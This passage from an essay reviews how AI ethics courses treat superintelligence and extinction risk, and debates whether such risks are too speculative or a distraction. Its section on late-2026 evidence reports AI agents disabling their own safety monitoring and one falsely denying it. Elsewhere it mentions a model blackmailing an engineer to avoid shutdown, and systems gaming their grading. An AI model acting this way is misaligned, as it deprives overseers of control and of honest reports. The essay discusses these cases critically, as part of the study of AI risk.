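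Those eight courses did not necessarily discuss superintelligence, because the category covers not only superintelligence and the singularity but also future technologies in general and the future of human jobs. A course with a single class on jobs could count. One debate in the category was between Elon Musk, who wanted governments to regulate AI before it caused trouble, and Mark Zuckerberg, who considered Musk's fears harmful.

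Garrett and colleagues also put the existential threat from AI in a different category, philosophy and morality, together with human dignity and the meaning of life. Fourteen courses covered a topic in that category. If none of them was also among the eight, as many as 22 of the 31 courses could have covered superintelligence, the singularity or extinction. But if most of the eight were about jobs and most of the fourteen about moral responsibility, the number could be two or three.

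Garrett and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as strong evidence of importance, because the categories overlap. A class on facial recognition, for instance, could belong under privacy, bias or law. Many of the syllabi came from a public list to which lecturers add their own, which favours lecturers who are active on social media and happy to share their materials. The percentages also don't measure teaching time, so a course that sets one article on the singularity counts as much as one that spends a month on it.

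Even so, some subjects were far more neglected than the future of AI. Only one syllabus mentioned accessibility for disabled people, and none mentioned the environmental impact of computing. Garrett and colleagues wanted more coverage of both, but did not ask for more or less coverage of superintelligence.

The study also covered 20 technical courses on AI and machine learning that included some ethics. These courses usually covered bias, fairness and privacy, sometimes as purely mathematical problems. Most left ethics to the last two classes, and one planned to discuss it only "if time allows". A lecturer who has an hour for ethics at the end of a machine learning course will probably spend it on something students may face in their first job.

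### Nine topics in 285

ChatGPT appeared after that study, and one might expect lecturers to have responded by giving more time to advanced AI. Hooper (2026), in *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, has the most recent figures. She searched Google for AI ethics syllabi from 2023 to 2025 and found 24 with enough detail to use, 22 of them from universities with the highest level of research activity. She then sorted 285 topics from these syllabi into four groups:

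| Group | What it covers | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Here and Now | Present uses of AI and their problems, such as biased algorithms | 127 |
| Practical Guidance | Principles and guidelines, such as fairness and security | 93 |
| Timeless Foundations | Ethical theories and basic definitions | 56 |
| Beyond the Horizon | Hypothetical futures, including AGI and the singularity | 9 |

Beyond the Horizon therefore made up about 3 percent of the topics. The gap between this figure and the 26 percent from 2020 doesn't show that lecturers have nearly dropped the subject, because Garrett and colleagues counted courses, while Hooper counted topics. Her syllabi have about twelve topics each, so if every one of her 24 courses had spent exactly one topic on AGI, the share of courses would be 100 percent but the share of topics only about 8 percent.

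The two results are compatible with no change in what courses teach. If six of Hooper's courses, a quarter of the total, each had one topic on the distant future, that would make six topics out of 285, or 2 percent, which is fewer than the nine she found. Those nine could have come from nine different courses or from only one or two. The categories also differ. A class on the future of jobs would have counted as "Future of AI" in 2020, whereas Hooper's coding rules classify the effects of automation on work as a present concern.

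The group has only nine topics, so a few borderline decisions would also change its share considerably. Hooper sorted the topics herself, and a second scholar checked her decisions, agreeing with at least 70 percent of them before the two discussed the rest. A class on alignment could reasonably go under practical guidance or the distant future. If six more such classes had been placed under the distant future, that group's share would have risen from 3 to 5 percent.

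Hooper's own interest was in the environment. She found nine topics on that too, mostly about present uses of AI, and concluded that AI ethics courses neglect the subject. By the same standard they neglect AGI, but whether that is wrong depends on how serious the risk is.

### Courses outside the United States

Javed, Nasir and colleagues (2022), in *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*, studied 166 courses at 105 universities around the world, though most of the courses were North American. They used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together. It might group "privacy", "breach" and "encryption", for example, if they often appear in the same syllabi. Two experts then named the topic of each group, based on its fifteen most probable words and some of the syllabi.

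Javed and colleagues identified five topics in course content: media and society, philosophy, responsibility, data security, and applications. Neither existential risk nor the singularity is among them, so superintelligence was not a major theme across the 166 courses, though lecturers may still have covered it. A single week on superintelligence might take up fifty words of a 2,000-word syllabus, and a program that sorts everything into five topics would probably group those words under philosophy. The sample also overlaps with the American one, because 123 of the courses came from the public list that Casey Fiesler, one of Garrett's co-authors, started.

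India is a better test of whether the American pattern holds elsewhere. For *AI Ethics Education in India*, Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025) reviewed 3,395 computing syllabi from leading engineering institutions and found AI ethics in only 75, about 2 percent. Of those 75 courses, 60 percent gave it a single session, and 7 percent were entirely about AI ethics. Privacy, law and data governance was the most common theme, at 42 percent.

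Mittal and colleagues identified eight themes, none of which is existential risk, AGI or the singularity. Twelve courses covered "AI safety and robustness", but this meant reliability, security and resistance to inputs designed to fool a system. Making a medical scanner's software harder to fool is safety work in this sense, and it requires no view about superintelligence. The closest match is in the theme on generative AI, which includes "value misalignment" and appeared in eight courses. The paper's literature review mentions existential threats and a safety test in which a language model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown, so Mittal and colleagues would probably have reported the subject if it had been common in the syllabi.

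### What the guidelines require

Computing departments in many countries plan their degrees using guidelines that professional societies revise about once a decade. *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024) is the current version, produced for the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the AI association AAAI. Its required material on the social impact of AI covers ethics, fairness, trust and explainability, privacy, human autonomy and oversight, and sustainability. An optional unit on robotics adds autonomous weapons. Neither list includes superintelligence, the singularity or human extinction.

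The guidelines have a separate chapter on society and ethics. ACM's *SEP CS Core*, a list of that chapter's core topics, comes closest to the subject at the start, with the social implications of computing in a world where AI's capabilities are "rapidly evolving". Its more specific entries on AI cover effects on well-being and politics, and uses in areas such as policing. ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2023 draft of the AI chapter, lists "philosophical issues" as an optional topic, so a lecturer could discuss superintelligence there.

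Lack of time explains much of this. *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* (Eaton and Epstein, 2024) describes the work of the committee for the AI chapter, on which Eaton and Epstein both served. The committee had to keep the required hours low enough for small colleges to manage. It gave AI 16 of the core curriculum's 270 hours, compared with none in the top tier of the 2013 guidelines. Three of the 16 hours are for applications and social impact, and in that time a lecturer has to work through a real application, explain what language and image generators can and can't do, and introduce six social issues.

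The omission is therefore weak evidence that the committee dismissed existential risk. It does show that the committee thought it less essential for every graduate to know about this risk than about fairness, privacy and sustainability. The guidelines are meant to last ten years, and Eaton and Epstein expect lecturers to decide which advances in AI to add in the meantime.

### Russell and Norvig's textbook

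Peter Norvig of Google, a member of the AI committee, wrote a textbook with Stuart Russell that does cover the risk. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has been the standard introduction to the subject since the 1990s. Over 90 percent of the Indian courses listed no reading specifically on AI ethics, and many relied on general textbooks such as this one. A few set a handbook or a book on AI ethics. For many computing students, this textbook may be the only book on their reading list that discusses ethics.

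The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, from 2009, lists six possible dangers of AI. The first is that people might lose their jobs to automation, and the last is that the success of AI "might mean the end of the human race". The book also discusses Good's intelligence explosion and Yudkowsky's idea of friendly AI, five years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But this material is in chapter 26 of 27, after hundreds of pages on search, logic and learning. Introductory courses rarely get that far, so many students who owned the book never had to read about human extinction.

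The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020) introduces the alignment problem in the first chapter, as a reason to doubt the usual way of designing intelligent machines. The previous edition covered it at the end, as one of several worries. The new edition's example is a chess program that can reason about the world beyond the board and tries to win by blackmailing its opponent. A student can now meet the problem in the first week of an ordinary AI course.

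### Separate courses on AI safety

Universities have also begun to offer whole courses on AI safety. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught one at Harvard in 2025. Lecturers can use Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), which begins with four ways AI could lead to catastrophe: malicious use, races between developers, accidents in careless organisations, and AI systems that escape human control. A course that follows the book would therefore start with extinction risk, whereas AI ethics courses usually start with bias or ethical theory.

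Some of these courses are in philosophy departments. In the forum post *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*, a lecturer describes one for students from many subjects, including computer science and psychology. The first week covers the foundations of AI, and students read the first 27 pages of Russell and Norvig's textbook and the first 16 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The second week introduces machine learning and deep learning.

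The lecturer put Bostrom in the first week, but the opening pages of *Superintelligence* are mostly about economic growth and the history of AI. Bostrom doesn't ask whether doom is the default outcome until chapter 8. Spending the first two weeks on how AI works makes sense for students who may never have written a program. Someone who doesn't know how engineers train a system will find it hard to judge whether they could train it to have safe goals.

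The lecturer also hopes that some students will consider a career in AI safety research, which is an unusual aim for a course in applied ethics, and plans to recommend a well-known AI safety course from outside the university towards the end of term. A lecturer in medical ethics may also hope to produce better doctors, but students can think clearly about euthanasia without first agreeing that it is an urgent problem. A student who decides that the risk from AI is negligible, however, has little reason to go into AI safety research. The lecturer can deal with this by also assigning good critics, such as Thorstad on the intelligence explosion or Gallow on instrumental convergence.

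The syllabus studies largely miss courses like this one. Hooper searched for the phrases "AI ethics course", "AI ethics syllabus" and "AI ethics curriculum", which would find few courses whose titles mention only safety. Her figures are a reasonable guide to what lecturers teach as AI ethics, but they understate how much universities teach about existential risk. If the separate courses keep growing, more students could study the risk every year while its share of AI ethics courses falls, because a lecturer in AI ethics can leave it to a colleague. Students who take only one of the two courses might then miss what the other covers, such as the argument about the paperclip machine in a safety course or the question of why a bank's algorithm keeps turning down black applicants in an ethics course.

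## Are these risks too speculative for applied ethics?

A lecturer may leave superintelligence out of an ethics course simply because nobody has built it. Critics call moral debate about technologies that do not exist and may never exist "speculative ethics". They developed their objection to it in the 2000s, in a dispute over nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Enthusiasts expected nanotechnology to bring brain implants, global abundance and perhaps immortality, and philosophers had begun to debate whether these would be good things.

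### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher and historian of science Nordmann (2007) described a pattern he saw in much of this debate, which he called "foreshortening the conditional". A writer begins with something that might become possible, such as a direct link between brains and computers, and goes straight to a problem that seems to need attention now, such as how to stop companies from reading people's thoughts. The writer doesn't mention how likely the link is or when anyone could build it.

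One of Nordmann's examples is about ageing. He accepts that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objects to the conclusion that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, because it treats supporting the research as a duty while ignoring how unlikely the research is to succeed.

Nordmann also thinks some of these questions make no sense, because people acquired their values as limited creatures and so have no standpoint from which to judge a being without those limits. This objection has some force against Kurzweil, who wants his readers to look forward to merging with machines, but almost none against Bostrom, because people can judge without a superhuman standpoint that it would be bad if everyone died.

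He is especially suspicious of growth curves. He writes that Kurzweil's plots have no standing among academic historians of technology, and that Moore's law held for decades partly because chip companies used it as a plan. He quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002, and about four years later they could send 40 bits, or five letters. According to the minutes, "a similar rate of progress" might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020.

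The result depends heavily on what "similar" means. At the same eight bits per letter, speech at 150 words a minute takes roughly 7,000 bits a minute. If the rate had kept multiplying by twenty every four years, patients would have reached that speed by about 2013, but if it had kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years, they would have managed about twenty letters a minute in 2020. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly had produced 62 words a minute through a brain implant. So Nordmann was right that nobody had good grounds for the date, but the forecast was much closer than he would have expected. He could fairly reply that the implant detects attempts to move the mouth, which is very different from reading thoughts.

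### Good and Bostrom put to the test

The grammar of I. J. Good's famous 1965 paragraph fits Nordmann's pattern. Good writes that an ultraintelligent machine "could" design better machines, that there "would" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine "is" the last invention people need ever make. These sentences give no reason to expect that anyone will build the machine, and Good adds, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." But his argument doesn't depend on the change of verb. It would be just as strong if he had written "would be the last invention", and readers would see more easily that they still needed a probability and a date for the machine.

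Nordmann applies his complaint to a 2006 essay in which Bostrom argued that it is at least as unwarranted to assume AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, as to assume the opposite. According to Bostrom, anyone who pictures the world of 2050 without human-level AI is making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so people should consider the possibility that intelligent machines will exist within fifty years. Nordmann takes this to mean that if we can't be sure something is impossible, we have reason enough to take it seriously. He accuses Bostrom of treating two outcomes as equally likely just because neither is certain, and compares him to creationists who want their doctrine taught because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution.

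This is unfair to Bostrom. "Could well turn out to be false" is a stronger claim than "is not certainly true", and he doesn't call the two outcomes equally likely. Nor does he write as if human-level AI will arrive. Someone who gave it a 20 percent chance by 2050 would expect it not to arrive by then, but could still agree that a fifty-year plan that ignores it is a gamble.

Nordmann's argument is stronger when he asks for evidence. The passage gives no reason for "could well". It also compares two extremes and omits the view, common at the time, that human-level AI would take another century or so. A reader in 2006 who looked elsewhere for reasons would have found many growth curves of the kind Nordmann distrusted.

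Bostrom's main argument is explicitly conditional. The foreshortening occurs when someone uses it to demand money or laws at once. Justifying that demand also requires knowing how soon a superintelligence might arrive and how long people would need to prepare. Engineers can wait for decades if it is a hundred years away and the control problem takes ten years to solve, but they are already late if it might come in twenty years and the problem takes thirty.

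### The singularity as a myth

Luciano Floridi and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia go further than Nordmann and dismiss the singularity as a myth. In a newspaper article, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) argued that Elon Musk was wrong to worry, and the standfirst of his essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* calls true AI "utterly implausible". Floridi (2022) gives a fuller version of the argument in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*. He compares the future of AI to a dark room, in which a visitor can panic about monsters or turn on the light. He writes that present and foreseeable machines have the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and that adding more zeros never makes a larger number.

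Floridi agrees that we would be in deep trouble if ultraintelligent machines appeared. But he adds that we would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared, and nobody plans for that. He thinks believers in the singularity exploit the ambiguity of the word "could". An earthquake could happen in Japan, and a relative you have never heard of could have just died and left you $10 million. Both are logically possible, but only the possibility of an earthquake gives us a reason to act.

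He groups ultraintelligence with the unknown relative and Bertrand Russell's teapot. Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to detect, orbits the sun. Nobody should believe this claim, even though it can't be disproved.

Floridi also mocks extrapolation by quoting a joke from *The Economist*, which noted that the average turkey had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30, and calculated that turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. Real growth often follows an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then flattens. That is a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's plots, but we can't use it to predict where the curve for AI will flatten. We know roughly where to expect the limit for turkeys, because a bird twice as large in every dimension weighs eight times as much on leg bones only four times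 as strong. Nobody has found a similar reason for machine ability to level off at the human level, and chess programs kept improving after they overtook the best players.

Floridi's own account of AI makes his dismissal harder to sustain. He thinks that AI has separated agency from intelligence, so that machines can act successfully without understanding anything. Bostrom's argument requires little more than this. His paperclip machine only has to find effective ways to make more paperclips, whether or not it understands them in any deep sense. Floridi can still deny that such agency will ever become general enough to defeat people, but then the dispute is about what machines will be able to do, and his abacus example doesn't help to answer that question.

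Ganascia (2017) called the singularity a myth in the title of his book, *Le mythe de la Singularité*. In the *UNESCO Courier*, Ganascia (2018) traced the idea of machines that rival people to ancient legends and science fiction. He argued that machines pose no existential threat because they have no will of their own and remain bound to the objectives people give them. But Bostrom's paperclip machine fits that description. It needs no will, and it covers the farmland with factories because it never departs from its objective.

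Ganascia also recalls that researchers founded AI in 1956 on the conjecture that people can describe every mental function precisely enough to program a computer to reproduce it. He writes that nothing since has disproved or conclusively proved this conjecture. If so, it is odd to call machines that match people at everything a myth, because whether they are possible is an unsettled scientific question.

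His history also includes the economist Herbert Simon's 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Critics later attacked such forecasts as reckless. A computer beat the champion in 1997, 29 years after Simon's deadline. Although skeptics in 1968 were right about the date, any who thought it would never happen were mistaken.

Floridi says he would change his mind if he saw evidence that something in present or foreseeable computer science makes ultraintelligence even remotely plausible. He saw none in 2022. The measurements of AI speeding up AI research are evidence of that kind, though they don't show that the process will end in superintelligence.

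### The cost of waiting

Ethicists who discuss only existing technologies will often arrive too late to influence them. James Moor, who had defined computer ethics by its policy vacuums, made this point in *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2005). His co-author John Weckert explains that Moor wanted ethics to be done before, during and after a technology's development, with ethicists working closely with the researchers. *The Historical Development of Ethics of Emerging Technologies* (2025) credits Moor's paper with setting the agenda for the whole field's shift from mostly reacting to mature technologies to trying to anticipate new ones.

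Genetic engineering shows what ethics can achieve before harm occurs. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. No such experiment had made anyone ill, but containment rules would have been much less useful after a dangerous organism had escaped. The comparison with superintelligence is imperfect, because the biologists already had the technique and could list the experiments that worried them.

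Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, cite the philosopher Rebecca Roache among the promoters of speculative ethics. Roache had answered Nordmann the year before, arguing that if ethicists avoided every scenario critics found too speculative, science would lack ethical guidance and some of the most important projects in ethics would be impossible. She called the issue of speculation a red herring. She thought people should focus on whatever does the most for what is valuable, whether or not it is happening now or is the most likely thing to happen.

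Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning supports her up to a point. Suppose a dam above a town has a one in 500 chance of failing each year, and a failure would cost $1 billion. The town should be willing to spend up to $2 million a year to remove the risk, even though the dam will probably hold for centuries. But this calculation relies on engineers' estimates of how often dams fail. Nobody can make such an estimate for superintelligence, so the same reasoning can lead back to fanaticism.

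Nordmann and Rip concede that speculation is part of ethics, since philosophers have always used invented cases to test ideas about right and wrong. Problems arise when readers mistake an invented case for a forecast. Philosophers can cause this mistake, because a technology seems more real once they debate its ethics. Nordmann and Rip observe that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical discussion of it. They want ethicists to assess the quality of a promise before debating what would follow from it, and complain that few people have any incentive to do this.

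*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation differently, arguing that it can reveal values people would otherwise overlook and let them ask questions nobody would otherwise raise. This is a good reason to imagine superintelligence, but it doesn't answer Nordmann and Rip's question about the quality of the promise.

### Foresight with stated methods

Philosophers can also try to make their speculation more disciplined. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, distinguishes two ways of doing ethics before a technology is finished. In the generic approach, an ethicist considers only features that nearly every version of the technology will have. For example, people knew early on that nuclear power would leave radioactive waste, so they could discuss what to do with it before anyone had settled on a design. In the forecasting approach, the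 ethicist predicts particular devices and uses, such as nanoparticles that carry a drug to one part of the body, and asks what problems they would cause. Forecasting identifies many more problems, but some may never arise.

Brey prefers forecasting where forecasts can be reliable. He considers engineers the best people to ask about the technology itself. For devices and their uses, he wants ethicists to start with published forecasts and then consult a mixed panel of experts, including historians, sociologists and marketing specialists, who can also judge whether those forecasts are plausible. Ideas may come from anywhere, including science fiction, as long as someone checks whether they are feasible. He criticises the European project ETICA for collecting other people's predictions without independently assessing most of them. He admits that even a thorough study will miss some developments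 and predict others that never happen.

Any AI system trained by rewarding high scores, whether a vacuum-cleaning robot or a superintelligence, may learn something other than what its engineers wanted. In Brey's terms, the alignment problem is therefore generic, like nuclear waste, and an ethicist can study it without making predictions.

Extinction is different, because it depends on forecasts about systems nobody has built, how much power people would give them, and whether anyone could stop them. Brey's mixed panel would be useful for these forecasts. Müller and Bostrom's survey of AI experts had no group of historians or sociologists, who might know more about how societies react when a new machine causes trouble.

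### Does Müller's argument let in vampires?

Vincent Müller gives a much shorter defence in the 2020 version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He argues that people who find the case against the singularity compelling still face "a significant possibility" of being wrong, because philosophy is not on what Kant called the secure path of a science, and perhaps AI isn't either. He concludes that the possible harm is so great that discussion is justified even if the probability of a singularity is very low.

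In the 2026 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he writes only that such people should acknowledge that they "might be wrong". This weakens his argument, because almost any belief might be wrong, while someone who speaks of a significant possibility is making a claim about this particular risk and can be asked for evidence.

People at conferences told Floridi that we should take the singularity seriously because it is better to be safe than sorry. He replied that, by that logic, you should always carry a wooden stake in case you meet a vampire. A colleague argued that people had once thought flying was impossible, so we should take the singularity seriously too. Floridi pointed out that the same reasoning would apply to becoming immortal, or to anything else. He was right, because past mistakes are a reason to be less sure when experts call something impossible, but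 they don't show which of those things will happen.

Imaginary catastrophes also come in opposing pairs. One person might warn that aliens will destroy humanity if it builds a superintelligence, and another that they will destroy it if it doesn't. Either might be right, and the harm would be equally great. Without evidence for one warning over the other, they cancel out, so "you might be wrong" can't justify any particular action.

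Müller can answer that he is justifying discussion, which takes little time. A seminar on vampires, for example, would take only an hour. But he had to choose ten debates for his entry and left vampires out, so in practice he must be applying some further test.

Nordmann's treatment of global warming suggests a test for whether a risk is too speculative. Governments and the public first satisfied themselves, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, that the warming was real or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it down. This standard is sensible for expensive action but too strict for discussion. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees, but continuous measurements of the gas began only in 1958. A philosopher who asked in 1950 what people would owe their descendants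 if Arrhenius was right would have been asking an excellent question, even though it would have failed Nordmann's test.

A risk seems worth discussing if somebody can explain how the catastrophe would happen, in steps that other people can check, and can offer some positive evidence for the doubtful steps. Vampires and Russell's teapot fail this test, but asteroid impacts pass easily because craters show that they have happened before.

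A topic can also deserve examination and then be dropped once the evidence settles it. For example, before the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists examined the idea and pointed out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with even greater energy for billions of years without creating such a black hole.

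When Nordmann wrote in 2007, there was only just enough evidence of a risk from superintelligence for applied ethics to consider it. The evidence justified academic discussion, but hardly a treaty. Bostrom had described how a machine with a badly chosen goal could destroy humanity, and anyone could check his reasoning. The best evidence that such a machine was possible was the human brain, which shows that matter can be intelligent. But Nordmann rightly warns that people may not be able to build everything the laws of physics allow.

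### What people have observed by late 2026

There is much more evidence now, some of it from AI companies. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that by the middle of that month OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own AI agents misbehaving. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

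These agents were nowhere near superintelligent, but they weakened the means people use to oversee them, doing on a small scale what Bostrom could only imagine in 2003. Why they did so remains unclear. Bostrom's machine would do it because oversight threatens its goal, but an agent that misreads an instruction may have no such reason.

The cases also don't show how common this behaviour is. If OpenAI's agents had carried out ten million tasks, 19 cases would be about one in 500,000. If the company noticed only one case in a hundred, the true rate would be about one in 5,000. Outsiders don't know how many tasks the agents carried out or what share of cases the company noticed.

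Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment first. He said that no incident had prompted this. The delay is evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, or want others to think they believe, but it does not measure the danger. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

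Forbes Australia (November 2026), in *"Sock puppets"*, reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI systems on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He argues that training rewards systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Researchers have observed AI systems gaming their scores many times. Christiano is extrapolating when he expects this to continue in much stronger systems, and when he expects those systems to be able to take over by late 2029.

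Waiting until 2029 will not tell us much about whether Christiano was right. If "high risk" means 30 percent, he would put the chance of no takeover at 70 percent, while someone who put the risk at 3 percent would put it at 97 percent. A reader who at first found the two estimates equally credible, and then saw no takeover, should still give Christiano's a 42 percent chance of being the better one. She would learn more by watching whether systems game their scores more or less often as they become more capable.

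Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect its effects to spread only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital that buys a program better than its radiologists, for instance, still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This gap is a good reason to doubt a takeover by 2029. Developers can't easily train a system to win allies or keep control of a country, because these tasks lack the checkable result that breaking into a computer has.

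Kapoor and colleagues' argument is weaker inside the AI companies, which can start using a new model as soon as they have trained it. OpenAI's agents weakened their monitoring without any outside institution, such as a hospital, having to reorganise first. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would end in superintelligence. They are extrapolating too, since they expect slow human institutions to keep limiting what AI does even as it takes over more of the work.

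By Nordmann's standard, the control of AI agents is no longer speculative. The agents exist, they have sometimes acted against their makers' wishes, and an ethicist doesn't have to imagine any new technology to ask whether a company may run agents it can't fully monitor. The acceleration of AI research nearly meets the standard, because METR has measured it at one company, though how much AI contributed to it is less certain. Human extinction still doesn't meet it, because it would require abilities that no AI system has shown. Philosophers can discuss extinction anyway, as philosophers in 1950 could have discussed the warming Arrhenius had predicted, but they should say how likely they think it is, and why, before recommending a response.

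## Does attention to extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Some critics object to talk of extinction whether or not it is speculative, because they think it takes attention and resources away from harm that AI already does. This is the distraction argument. In full, it runs:

1. People and institutions have limited attention, time and money.
2. Existential risk from AI takes up a share of these.
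3. That share would otherwise go to present harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance and misinformation.
4. Present harms deserve it more.
5. So existential risk should get less attention than it does now.

Attention is limited, and any subject people discuss takes up some of it. But it is hard to know where the attention given to extinction would otherwise have gone, because that means comparing the world with one in which nobody worried about extinction. Whether present harms deserve that attention more is partly an ethical question, and also depends on how likely extinction is.

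### What the critics fear

The argument became common in 2023, after hundreds of experts signed the public statement about extinction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe several versions of it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Timnit Gebru saw the warnings as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies, and questioned the credibility of those who had switched from praising AI to fearing it. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention.

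The journal *Nature* made this argument in an editorial that June. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay written in reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors thought such talk encourages countries to race one another to build AI, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. They also thought it lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion. The worry about a race is only partly about distraction, since a race could make present harms worse even if people paid them just as much attention.

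Other critics object mainly to the statement's wording, which called extinction from AI a "global priority". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Narayanan and Howard, 2023) argues that global priorities should be the most important and urgent problems humanity faces. In the *Noema* essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that some research on extinction is worthwhile but don't want governments to rank the risk with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

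The *Noema* essay gives the clearest account of how the distraction would work. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what to notice. Rules written to prevent extinction may also be poorly suited to other problems. For example, a ban on publishing the inner workings of powerful models might help keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it would make it harder for outsiders to inspect AI systems and easier for a few companies to form a monopoly.

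Richards and colleagues add that the effect runs only one way, so work on present harms does not impair work on extinction. That can't be true of time and money, since a researcher who spends a year on biased hiring software can't also spend it on the control problem. They may mean that work on present harms also reduces the risk of extinction, which is sometimes true, as when engineers learn to detect manipulative behaviour in existing systems.

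### Jecker and her critics

The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and four colleagues took up the argument in *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. The paper begins with a Buddhist tale about a hare that feels a fruit drop on its head and concludes that the Earth is ending. The hare runs, other animals join in, and the stampede would have carried them all into the sea if a lion hadn't stopped them.

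Jecker and colleagues mainly add an argument about conflicts of interest, in which a secondary interest such as money tends to bias someone's judgement. AI companies profit from AI, so people who rely on the companies' leaders for ethical guidance are relying on biased advisers. The bias can be unconscious, and it can come from things other than money. Most of the powerful companies are in rich Western countries, and their staff may mistake local concerns for universal ones. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, in which African and South American countries were not represented.

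Jecker and colleagues then list what they think people are overlooking. In a preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. An average American household generates a new piece of digital data every six seconds, while an average Mozambican one generates none, so developers who train AI on such data will tend to miss what Mozambicans need. Jecker and colleagues also want people to weigh other existential risks, such as nuclear war and drug-resistant infections, and the benefits that a slowdown in AI development could delay. For example, researchers have already used AI to find two antibiotics, halicin and abaucin, that can kill some of the most dangerous bacteria. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version for a journal's blog, recommends working with the communities that AI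 harms and letting them propose solutions.

These harms are real, and company leaders are poor guides to the ethics of their own products. But Jecker and colleagues offer little evidence that concern about extinction displaces concern about anything else. They cite a 2023 poll in which *Nature* asked 1,600 scientists about AI in research, and 58 percent said that it could entrench bias or discrimination. That result gives little sign that months of headlines about extinction had distracted these scientists from bias. The poll is weak evidence either way, because people who answer questions about research tools are likely to think of everyday problems.

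Jecker and colleagues also reach a milder conclusion than their complaint suggests. They recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns. Carissa Véliz, who gave the subject one of the 37 chapters in her handbook, could fully agree with that recommendation.

The journal published several replies. Leonard Fleck agreed with Jecker and thought that dwelling on remote risks was dangerous in medicine, where AI already raises problems of justice. Hongnan Ye argued that reducing health inequality is urgent whether or not anyone builds more powerful AI. Tumilty (2024) criticized longtermists more harshly in *A Sleight of Hand*. She called it "a nifty trick" to let uncertain benefits for endless future people outweigh concrete harm to living ones, especially when the result often suits the status, power and profits of the people doing the calculation.

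Aorigele Bao and Yi Zeng made the most useful objection, which is that existential risk gets a great deal of attention but no matching share of resources. They think this is because people treat it as a distant threat and rarely turn their concern into practical projects. If they are right, extinction may displace other subjects in the headlines without taking much money from them. They suggested using the attention that existential risk attracts to interest people in AI ethics as a whole. Jecker and colleagues answered the replies in *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024), where they said the commentators had raised concerns they had not considered.

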